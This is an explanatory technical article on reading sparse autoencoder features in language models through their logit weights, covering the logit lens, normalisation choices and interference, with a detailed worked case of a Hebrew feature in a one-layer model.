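# Reading a language model feature's meaning from its effect on next-token predictions

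## What a feature is and how a model scores the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single bytes. At each position in a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. To produce these scores, the model computes long vectors of numbers called activations. A feature is one learned direction in the space of those vectors. It has a strength at each token, also called its "activation", which is zero on most text.

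In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted 4,096 such features from a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic. One of them activates most strongly on Hebrew text and also raises the scores of Hebrew characters as the next token. These two effects depend on different vectors, and nothing in the method that finds features guarantees that they will match.

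### From a token to a list of scores

Suppose the text so far ends in a Hebrew letter. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first looks up the letter's token in an embedding table to get a vector. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

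The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, the part that contains the neurons). Attention brings in information from earlier positions, for example that the last twenty tokens were Hebrew too. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself: a layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input, computes something, and adds its result back in. At the end the stream is therefore a plain sum,

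$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\ell} \left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right),$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP layers of block $\ell$ added. A final normalisation rescales this sum to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, then turns it into logits:

$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(x_{\text{final}}).$$

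A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix with the normalised residual stream, so a token scores high when the stream points along its row.

Because the stream is a sum, we can take a single vector that some part of the model added and estimate what it contributes to each logit. This is only an approximation, because the normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole sum, and the vector may also affect the logits indirectly through later layers. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the direct path with a transformer that has no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model's predictions depend only on the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, and a feature's vector can follow it just as an embedding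 does.

### Only differences between logits count

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do three tokens with logits 102, 101 and 100. Conversely, *AutoTool* (2025) proves that two sets of logits give identical probabilities only when they differ by a constant. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits, since $\log(p_a/p_b) = z_a - z_b$, but not their overall level.

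So a feature cannot promote every token. Adding 2 to the logit of every Hebrew token has the same effect on the predictions as subtracting 2 from the logit of every other token, so "promotes" and "suppresses" only make sense relative to a chosen baseline. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logit effects so that their median is zero. Subtracting the mean also works. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) does this for commercial models whose interfaces typically return log-probabilities but not logits, since centring the log-probabilities gives the same vector as centring the logits.

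The same change in a token's logit can also change its probability by very different amounts, depending on the token's starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the token's odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. A token at 50% rises to 88%, while a token at 0.1% rises to about 0.7% and will still almost never appear. We always need a context to state a feature's effect on probabilities, though we can state its effect on logits at least roughly without one.

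The shift rule has an exception. Some models pass each logit through a tanh curve before the softmax, replacing $z$ with $s\tanh(z/s)$ so that no logit can exceed the cap $s$. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every logit before the cap does change the predictions. With a cap of 30, logits of 10 and 0 come out about 9.6 apart, but if 30 is added to both first, they come out only 3.3 apart. In these models, a common shift cancels only if it is applied after the cap.

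### Why neurons are the wrong unit

A model's individual neurons, the coordinates of its MLP layer, are mostly not useful units for understanding the model. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. We can't find a single meaning for such a neuron from either its inputs or the tokens it predicts, because both are mixed.

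The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because most features are inactive most of the time. For example, features for Korean and Hebrew are good candidates for sharing neurons, since a passage is rarely in both languages.

Superposition is not the only cause of mixed neurons. In a toy case from the same paper, there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training a model to predict text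 can therefore favor mixed neurons even without superposition, which is partly why the researchers gave up on building models whose neurons each respond to one thing and instead decomposed the activations of an ordinary model.

### How a sparse autoencoder defines a feature

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is,

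$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\right),$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i \, d_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $b_i$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off until the dot product clears a threshold. Training minimises

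$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

in which the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises having much switched on at once. (Bricken and colleagues fix every $d_i$ at length one, so that the autoencoder can't dodge the penalty by shrinking activations and stretching directions.)

Their dictionary of 4,096 features described a layer of only 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues later trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a good deal of the model's state may lie outside the features.

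The two studies also attach the autoencoder in different places. Templeton and colleagues apply it to the residual stream, so a decoder direction is already a vector in the stream. In the one-layer model, the autoencoder is on the MLP neurons, so $d_i$ has to pass through the MLP's output matrix to reach the residual stream.

The encoder direction appears only in the formula for $f_i$, so it helps determine when the feature is on and has no other influence. The decoder direction appears only in the reconstruction. When the Hebrew feature has activation 5, it adds $5d_i$ to the rebuilt vector, and the feature affects later computation only through that term. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a feature as the pair of vectors, whereas earlier work usually identified it with the decoder direction alone.

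The distinction between a feature's encoder and decoder directions matters because the two are not always nearly parallel. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder. Liu and Deng report an average of about 0.8 in most layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in its early layers. The averages they report for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B are well below the Gemma values throughout the model.

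A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ because detecting something among similar things is a different task from representing it once found. For example, the one-layer model has three features for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their decoder directions are close together, as one would expect of features with similar effects. Their encoder directions are further apart, which helps the autoencoder avoid confusing one kind of string with another.

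The autoencoder's training objective does not include the model's logits. If a feature pushes the model's predictions in a sensible direction, that is new evidence about the feature, because the autoencoder was not optimised to produce that effect.

### Where the usual label comes from

A newly trained dictionary is a numbered list of unlabeled vectors. To name feature 416, researchers normally run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and pull out the passages where it is highest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. Another language model, called the explainer model, receives passages with the activations marked and writes a short description of what they share. This description is an input-side label, such as "Hebrew text".

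Bricken and colleagues tested such labels by having Claude write a description of each feature and then, using only that description, predict the feature's activation on 540 tokens of text it had not seen. They scored the description by how well the predicted ranking of tokens matched the true one. This is a decent check on whether the label describes when the feature fires.

Labels based only on the top passages can mislead, because many neurons appear to have a single meaning at their highest activations but respond to a mixture of things at lower ones. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages from the whole range of activations. Features have a milder form of the same problem. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds at full strength to the bridge and weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Activating passages also don't show misses, such as the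 Hebrew sentences on which a Hebrew feature stays off. Templeton and colleagues found misses harder to measure than false alarms.

Better sampling would help with all of that, but it would not answer Liu and Deng's objection that such a label is correlational. Even a perfectly accurate label can leave open what would change in the model if the feature were off. For example, one feature from a smaller dictionary for the one-layer model fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing, so "the word 'the' in mathematics" would be a fair label. The feature also fires on "special" and "this", which would look like noise if we didn't know its effect on the output. It raises the scores of words like "denominator" and "latter", so it predicts the rest of a noun phrase, which can follow any of the three trigger words.

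### Tokens that are pieces of letters

Interpreting a feature from its effect on next-token predictions means reading lists of tokens, and for Hebrew those lists can look garbled because of how computers store text. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter and two for each letter of the Hebrew alphabet. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) groups Hebrew with Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic as two-byte scripts, while Thai and Devanagari characters take three bytes.

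The first of the two bytes selects a run of 64 characters, and the second selects one character from that run. The letters from alef to tav are all in the same run, so they all begin with the byte written \xd7. Alef is \xd7 followed by \x90, and tav is \xd7 followed by \xaa. Most of the vowel points are in the previous run and begin with \xd6.

Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, operate on these bytes and ignore the letters. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), this practice began with GPT-2 and continues in the tokenizers of Llama-3 and several other models. Training such a tokenizer starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A common Hebrew letter may therefore become one token, while a rare one may remain split into two single-byte tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) notes that any character outside the 128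 in ASCII can be split this way. Merges can also cross the boundary between characters. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a token made of a space and the first byte of a Cyrillic letter, and many different letters share that token. The Hebrew equivalent would be a space merged with \xd7.

A token that contains only half a letter, such as \xd7, can't be displayed normally because it is not valid UTF-8 on its own. Some tools print the code \xd7 and others print a replacement symbol. Tools that display GPT-2's internal vocabulary use a stand-in character for every byte, and the stand-in for \xd7 is the multiplication sign, ×. A reader who sees a column of multiplication signs among a feature's top tokens could easily mistake the feature for one about arithmetic.

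The first byte is also stronger evidence than the second. In valid UTF-8, the byte \xd7 can only start a character, and nearly every character it starts is Hebrew, so a feature that promotes it is almost certainly promoting Hebrew. The byte \x90 completes the Hebrew letter alef after \xd7, but it completes the Cyrillic capital А after \xd0, and it also appears in characters from many other scripts.

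## Computing a feature's logit weights

To find out which tokens a feature promotes, we can follow its decoder direction to the output as if no later layer existed. When feature $i$ has activation $f_i$, it adds $f_i d_i$ to the residual stream. The unembedding is linear, so if we ignore the final normalisation for now, this addition changes the logits by

$$\Delta z = W_U (f_i d_i) = f_i \, (W_U d_i).$$

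The feature's logit weights are the entries of $W_U d_i$, one for each token in the vocabulary. The weight for token $t$ is the dot product $u_t \cdot d_i$, where $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. It is the change in that token's logit per unit of activation. A token has a large positive weight when its row is long and points roughly the same way as the decoder direction.

### A worked example

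A toy model has a three-dimensional residual stream, a five-token vocabulary, and a Hebrew feature whose decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The Hebrew letter shin, ש, has the unembedding row (2, 1, 0), so the feature's logit weight for this token is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The table lists the other weights and invented starting logits for a context in which the model predicts English.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit weight | Starting logit | Probability, feature off | Probability, activation 1.5 | Probability, activation 3 |
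|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ש | (2, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 0 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 39.4% |
| \xd7 | (1, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 1 | 3.2% | 41.4% | 58.8% |
| "the" | (−0.5, 0, 1) | −0.4 | 4 | 63.6% | 22.7% | 0.9% |
| "." | (0, −0.5, 1) | −0.3 | 3 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| "dog" | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 8.6% | 5.6% | 0.4% |

At activation 1.5, the logit of ש rises by 1.5 × 2.2 = 3.3, and the logit of "the" falls by 0.6. The probability of ש rises from 1.2% to 20.6%, while that of "the" drops from 63.6% to 22.7%. The byte \xd7 has a smaller weight than ש but becomes the most likely token because its logit was 1 higher to begin with. The token "dog" has a weight of zero but still loses over a third of its probability, since the probabilities must sum to one. Sorting tokens by logit weight therefore ranks them by how much the feature raises their logits, which can differ from their order by probability.

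Odds are easier to work with than probabilities here. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the feature multiplies the ratio $p_a/p_b$ by

$$\exp\big(f_i\,(w_a - w_b)\big),$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their logit weights. This factor doesn't depend on the starting logits or on the rest of the vocabulary. For ש against "the" at activation 1.5, it is exp(1.5 × 2.6) = exp(3.9), or about 49.

Doubling the activation squares the factor, to exp(7.8), or about 2,440. At a tenth of the original activation, the factor is only exp(0.39), or about 1.5. At least along the direct path, a feature's weak activations therefore affect the next token much less than their size suggests. Probabilities, unlike odds, level off. Raising the activation from 1.5 to 3 increases the probability of ש only from 20.6% to 39.4%, because by then its main competitor is \xd7, which the same feature promotes almost as strongly.

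### Features inside an MLP layer

The formula above assumes that the decoder direction is already a vector in the residual stream. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, it is a vector over the MLP neurons, so the product is longer. Written from left to right, it is

$$d_i \, W_{\text{down}} \, \pi \, L \, W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ contains the MLP's output weights and maps the direction from the neurons into the residual stream. The next two factors replace the final layer norm with a linear map. The projection $\pi$ subtracts the average of the vector's entries, and the diagonal matrix $L$ rescales each coordinate by a fixed amount. The last factor is the unembedding, transposed relative to the $W_U$ above because the vector is now on the left.

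$L$ is the only approximation in the product. Layer norm subtracts the average, which is linear because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It also rescales by an amount that depends on everything else in the stream, and $L$ treats that amount as constant. In a one-layer model, only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the MLP, so apart from that approximation the product captures the feature's entire effect on the logits. This near-linearity was one reason the researchers chose to study such a small model.

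If we replace $d_i$ with a vector that is 1 for one neuron and 0 for all others, the same product gives that neuron's logit weights. Researchers computed such weights before sparse autoencoders came into use on language models.

### Where the method comes from

*interpreting GPT*, a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), introduced the idea of applying the unembedding before the end of the model and named it the logit lens. The post converts GPT-2's residual stream at each of the model's 48 layers into token scores, as though that layer were the last. The early layers sometimes produce nonsense, but the middle ones often produce reasonable guesses that later layers refine. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an intermediate guess was "oreceptor", and later layers produced the correct "oregressive".

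A model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and undo the rotations at the end, so that its predictions stayed the same but its intermediate states decoded to gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the stream tends to keep the same coordinates throughout. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes spread over the layers. Both reasons also apply to a feature's decoder direction, because multiplying it by the unembedding makes sense only if the feature's layer uses roughly the same coordinates as the last layer.

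The logit lens decodes a whole hidden state. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same projection to single weight vectors. An MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons of each neuron's activation $m$ times a fixed vector $v$. Because the exponential turns sums into products, each neuron multiplies the probability of token $t$ by $\exp(m \, u_t \cdot v)$ before renormalisation, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. The researchers call $u_t \cdot v$ the static score, because it is the same for every input, and $m$ the dynamic coefficient. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the logit weight is the static score and the activation is the dynamic coefficient.

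They also tested whether static scores mean anything to a reader. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 top-scoring tokens of 280 such vectors from two models. In GPT-2, they matched 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The gap is large, but the scores for random vectors are well above zero, so a few related tokens at the top of a list are weak evidence. (In the Wikipedia model, all the concepts found in random vectors were groups of names, which fill much of its vocabulary.)

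Projecting an MLP layer's whole output worked much less well. Excluding concepts made up of stopwords and punctuation, the students could match only 11.8% of GPT-2's top tokens, compared with 36.7% for single neurons' vectors. The method depends on choosing the right components to project, which is a reason to apply it to dictionary features. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) did this for residual stream features in GPT-2 small, using the plain product of each feature's decoder direction and the unembedding matrix.

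Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared projecting either the encoder or the decoder direction onto either the input embedding or the unembedding. They had an explainer model describe the resulting tokens, then scored the descriptions. Projecting the decoder direction onto the unembedding generally did best. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 27% of the descriptions from this pairing passed, against 14% for the encoder with the unembedding, although with only 64 features the confidence intervals overlap.

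The comparison gives limited support for using the decoder with the unembedding, because the score measured how well a description predicted the inputs that activate the feature, not the feature's effect on the output. In a larger sample from Gemma-2-2B, the decoder scored 41% with the unembedding and 37% with the embedding. This model has tied embeddings, so both matrices contain the same numbers, and the four-point gap must come from noise or from differences in how the two calculations treat normalisation. The derivation is a better argument, because the decoder is the vector that the feature adds and the unembedding is the matrix that scores the result. Liu and Deng use the encoder with the embedding separately, to measure which input tokens the feature recognises.

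### Which normalisation to use

The final normalisation is where published versions of the formula differ most. Many current models use RMSNorm,

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, $g$ is a learned gain for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. GPT-2's layer norm also subtracts the average of the entries at the start and adds a learned bias at the end.

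Bloom and Lin omit the normalisation from their formula. Gur-Arieh et al. and Liu and Deng apply it to the decoder direction alone, as if nothing else were in the residual stream. A third option is to run the model on real text, record $\sigma$ at positions where the feature is active, and divide by that.

The choice of $\sigma$ can't change the order of a feature's token list, because it scales every weight by the same positive number, but it does change the size of the predicted effect. In the worked example, if the normalisation in a real context divides the stream by 2, all the weights halve, and the odds factor for ש against "the" falls from about 49 to exp(1.95), or about 7. Normalising the decoder direction alone gives a $\sigma$ of 0.58, so the weights grow by a factor of 1.73 and the odds factor rises to about 860. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure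 would enlarge a decoder direction of length one by a factor of 48, before counting the gain.

Normalising a decoder direction on its own also removes the effect of the activation, since $\mathrm{Norm}(5d_i)$ and $\mathrm{Norm}(0.1d_i)$ are equal. Multiplying the resulting weights by an activation therefore doesn't give the change in logits. The method's advantages are that it needs no text and puts features on a common scale even if their decoder directions differ in length. A common scale can matter for summary statistics of the weights. When Liu and Deng computed the entropy of each feature's top 100 scores without normalisation, nearly all the values were close to the maximum.

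They acknowledge that the lone-vector version is an approximation and defend it by showing that it mostly preserves rank order. Average rank correlations between normalised and unnormalised scores were between about 0.88 and 0.99 in the layers they sampled, but they measured these on attention scores, not logits. For a token list, the algebra above already shows that $\sigma$ does not change the order.

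The gain $g$ can reorder tokens because it scales some coordinates more than others. It applies to every vector before the unembedding, so the product should include it. Some analysis software multiplies the gain into the unembedding when it loads a model, so the plain product already includes it. Two published lists for the same feature may differ only because one includes the gain and the other doesn't.

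The calculation should leave out the layer norm's bias, which is present whether or not the feature is active and so cancels when we compare the two cases. Applying GPT-2's full layer norm to a lone decoder direction would add the same per-token numbers to every feature's list, and common tokens would tend to move up in every list as a result. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found a correlation of 0.66 between the bias's contribution to the logits and the logarithm of token frequency.

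Dividing by a $\sigma$ from real text gives weights in actual logit units, which makes it the best choice for predicting what the feature does in a particular context. It costs a run of the model, and the answer varies from one position to the next. It also still treats $\sigma$ as constant when the feature itself contributes to it. If $x$ is the final residual stream and $z$ the current logits, then for RMSNorm the change in the logits for a small activation is

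$$\Delta z \approx f_i\left[\frac{W_U (g \odot d_i)}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{x \cdot d_i}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\, z\right].$$

The first term is the logit weight multiplied by the context's scale. The second term appears because adding a vector that points along $x$ makes $x$ longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream. This term is zero when the decoder direction is perpendicular to the stream and small when the feature accounts for little of the stream's length.

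Logit weights need one more correction in models that cap their logits, because the weights describe logits before the cap. The cap applies a tanh curve, which flattens as logits grow. With a cap of 30, a token whose logit is 25 before the cap gains only about 0.53 for each unit of logit weight, while a token near zero gains almost the full unit. Since the reduction differs between tokens, it can change how they rank. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for splitting token scores into contributions from shared features, leaves two Gemma-4 models out of its main comparison because of this cap.

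### The zero point, unused tokens and the bottom of the list

A feature's logit weights have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to all of them cancels in the softmax. This constant can be large, since any component that all rows of the unembedding share, such as the mean row that He and colleagues separate out, adds the same amount to every weight.

Setting the median to zero removes the shift and makes the typical token the baseline. In the worked example the median is already zero. The mean is 0.7 because the two Hebrew tokens raise it, and subtracting it would give "dog" a weight of −0.7, as though the feature suppressed that token. In a realistic vocabulary, a few hundred Hebrew tokens among tens of thousands would move the mean much less. The choice between median and mean matters more for features that promote a large share of the vocabulary.

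Tokens that almost never occur in the training text cause a different problem. The model rarely has to predict them, so training does little to align their unembedding rows with the contexts where they belong. Such a token's dot product with a decoder direction can be large by accident, and just one at the top of a list can mislead a reader. Bricken and colleagues exclude extremely rare and never-used tokens from their weight distributions. Removing tokens with almost no occurrences is safe, but keeping only common tokens could delete the ones that identify a feature like the Hebrew one, since those may be rare themselves. For comparison, Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens Bricken and colleagues used.

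After centring, the bottom of the list shows which tokens the feature suppresses relative to the typical one. Because the autoencoder's activations are never negative, the feature can vary in strength but can't reverse and start promoting those tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give their explainer model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.

The tokens with the highest logit weights are usually more informative than those with the lowest. Bloom and Lin found the lowest tokens often uninterpretable and say that it is rare for both ends to make sense. One apparent exception was feature 2896 in GPT-2 small, which promotes "Mr" and men's names, while its ten lowest tokens are mostly about women. Both ends together suggest a contrast between genders, while the top alone suggests a feature for male names. A gender contrast also fits with where the feature often fires, on punctuation after words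 like "he" and "his". Reading the lowest tokens requires no extra computation, so they are worth checking even if they are usually noise.

### Cost and missing information

Computing logit weights requires the model's weights, the dictionary and one matrix multiplication, but no text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation needed to describe every MLP neuron in Gemma-2-2B. Collecting activating examples from 25,000 short passages took 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, about 140 times the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ needed for the projection. Their estimate assumes six operations per parameter for each token of text, the usual figure for training. Running the model without training it takes about two, which lowers the ratio to around 46. For a single neuron or feature, the projection needs fewer operations than running the model on one token.

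Computing logit weights requires no text, so it also works for features with no known activating text. Bricken and colleagues found 168 features in the one-layer model's dictionary that never activated on 100 million examples, but each still has a complete list of logit weights. Such a list may help find inputs that activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the projection with a second method, which amplifies the feature, to get token lists for supposedly dead Gemma-2 features. Prompts built from these lists activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers.

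Because of the same property, logit weights don't show how often or how strongly a feature fires. If the Hebrew feature in the worked example never exceeded an activation of 0.1, it would multiply the odds of ש against "the" by at most 1.3, but its list of tokens would be the same. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that a feature might fire only where other features make its promoted tokens extremely unlikely. Such a feature could have large weights and strong activations but hardly any visible effect on the predictions.

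In models with more than one layer, the biggest omission is everything that happens after the feature writes to the stream. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, derive the total effect by differentiating the logits with respect to the feature's activation. Leaving out normalisation, and writing $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ for the matrices that describe how the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$ respond to a small change in their input, they get

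$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial f_i} = W_U \left[\prod_{k} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\right] d_i,$$

with the product running over all the later layers. If only one layer remains, the bracket expands to $I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A$. The identity matrix $I$ is the direct path, on which the decoder direction reaches the unembedding unchanged. The other terms are routes on which attention, the MLP or both react to the feature and write something new. Logit weights keep only the first term, the direct effect. With ten layers to go there are 2²⁰ terms, about a million, and nothing in the algebra requires the direct one to be the largest. Most of the others may be tiny, but their sum can outweigh the direct effect, particularly for features in early layers. The total effect also depends on the text, because the $J$ matrices differ from one context to another.

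## The Hebrew feature and its companions in a one-layer model

The Hebrew feature comes from an experiment that Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023. They trained a tiny transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Because the model has only one layer, a feature's logit weights capture nearly all of its effect on the output. The researchers also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start. Features are named by model, dictionary and number, so the Hebrew feature, A/1/416, is feature 416 in dictionary 1 of model A.

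"Towards Monosemanticity" closely examines four features, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. For each, it tests whether the feature is on only in its supposed context, is on throughout that context, and affects the output in a fitting way. It also checks that no single neuron does the same job and that the second model has a similar feature. The paper calls the four cherry-picked, because simple rules about characters can identify all four contexts. A rule for text about fantasy games, another topic in the dictionary, would be much harder to write. The four cases show that such features exist, but they are not a fair sample of the dictionary. Hebrew features also appear in much larger models. The ten tokens most promoted by one such feature, listed on the website Neuronpedia, are all Hebrew letters or short Hebrew strings.

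### When the Hebrew feature fires

To check when the feature fires without relying on hand-picked examples, the researchers scored text by

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Hebrew})}{P(s)} = \log P(\text{Hebrew} \mid s) - \log P(\text{Hebrew}),$$

where $s$ is a string that ends at the current token. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. They set $P(\text{Hebrew} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string belongs to Hebrew's Unicode range, and to $10^{-10}$ if any does not. For a lone byte such as \xd7, they used the share of its occurrences that belong to Hebrew text. The score is positive for pure Hebrew and strongly negative for almost everything else. For Arabic, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens, the same formula gives about +6.6 or −16.4 in natural logarithms.

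When A/1/416 fires strongly, the text is almost always Hebrew. It also fires weakly on other text, especially in other non-Latin scripts. Across all activations, its correlation with the score is a fairly modest 0.55. The correlation is not higher partly because the score treats spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew even within a Hebrew sentence, where the feature often fires strongly.

A companion feature, A/1/1016, may account for more of it. This feature fires on the byte \xd7 and promotes the bytes that can complete a Hebrew letter. A separate feature for this position makes sense because different tokens can follow. The token after a complete letter may be another letter, a space, or the \xd7 that starts a letter with no token of its own, whereas the token after \xd7 must be a completing byte. A single feature for both positions would promote many impossible tokens at each.

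A/1/416 promotes \xd7, and if the model outputs that byte, A/1/1016 fires on it and promotes the byte that finishes the letter. The two features are linked through the text, since neither feeds into the other inside the model. Bricken and colleagues found similar pairs for other scripts. For example, the Tamil letter ண becomes the token \xe0\xae followed by \xa3, and one feature handles the prefix while another handles the ending.

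No neuron closely matches the Hebrew feature. The most similar one, neuron 489, has a correlation of only 0.1 with it. This neuron is also the closest match for the Arabic feature, because it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also searched for neurons with Hebrew letters among their top examples and found none.

### Two modes in the logit weights

A histogram of the Hebrew feature's logit weights has two peaks. Most of the vocabulary is in a broad peak around zero. A much smaller peak, far to the right, consists of Hebrew characters and incomplete pieces of them such as \xd7. This second peak is the main evidence that the feature promotes Hebrew.

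The main peak is noticeably wide, although an ideal Hebrew feature would presumably not affect unrelated tokens. The leading explanation is interference, and a comparison between the two models supports it. For each feature in model A, the researchers found the feature in model B whose activations were most correlated with it over 41 million tokens. The Hebrew feature's match, B/1/1901, has a correlation of 0.92 and also has a second mode. The median correlation across the dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons.

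Logit weights correlate much less well between the two models than activations do. For the Arabic feature and its match, the activations correlate at 0.91 but the logit weights at only 0.23. On a scatter plot of the two sets of weights, the Arabic tokens cluster at the top right, with high weights in both models, while the other tokens form a nearly round cloud. Both features promote the same tokens, and their weights on the other tokens look like noise.

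A correlation of 0.23 sounds like poor agreement, but it is what we should expect when few tokens matter. Suppose that 1% of the vocabulary sits 5.5 standard deviations above the rest in both models, and that everything else about the weights is independent noise. The promoted tokens then stand out clearly in both lists, yet the correlation over the whole vocabulary is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 5.5^2}{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 5.5^2 + 1} \approx 0.23.$$

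A more extreme pair of features fires on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as @pone.0082392. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. Both features predict the full stop that comes next, the only token with a large weight in both models. A better way to compare features is to multiply each one's activation at each position by its logit weight for the token that actually follows. On this measure, features that fired on the same tokens in the two models generally also predicted the same tokens.

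Interference is hard to avoid because every feature has to reach the logits through the residual stream, which has only 128 dimensions, so no decoder direction can be perpendicular to all the unrelated token rows. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in absolute value. Among 50,000 random token rows, the best match for a given direction would have a similarity of about 0.35.

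Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern in a model where they could tell real weights from interference weights, which are noise. They trained the model to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and recover each one. Then they removed the feature-to-feature weights one at a time and recorded the change in loss. The weights formed a large central peak and a small peak to the right, much like the Hebrew histogram, and the weights that mattered to the loss were on the right. When they trained a second toy model, the real weights were again positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those of the first. They describe the work as very preliminary. Their histogram also pools the weights of all features, whereas the Hebrew one shows a single feature.

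It would be convenient if interference always stayed near zero, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found that it doesn't. They trained a new one-layer model and measured how much individual weights help its predictions. If a feature with activation $f$ has logit weight $w$ for token $j$, and the model gives that token probability $p_j$, then removing the weight changes the loss by

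$$\Delta \ell = \ln\!\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-fw})\right) + \begin{cases} fw & \text{if } j \text{ is the actual next token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When $fw = 3$ for a token that is not the right answer, removing the weight improves the loss by about 0.1 if the token's probability is 10%, but only by about 0.000001 if its probability is one in a million. Training therefore does very little to correct a large weight on a token that is never plausible when the feature is on.

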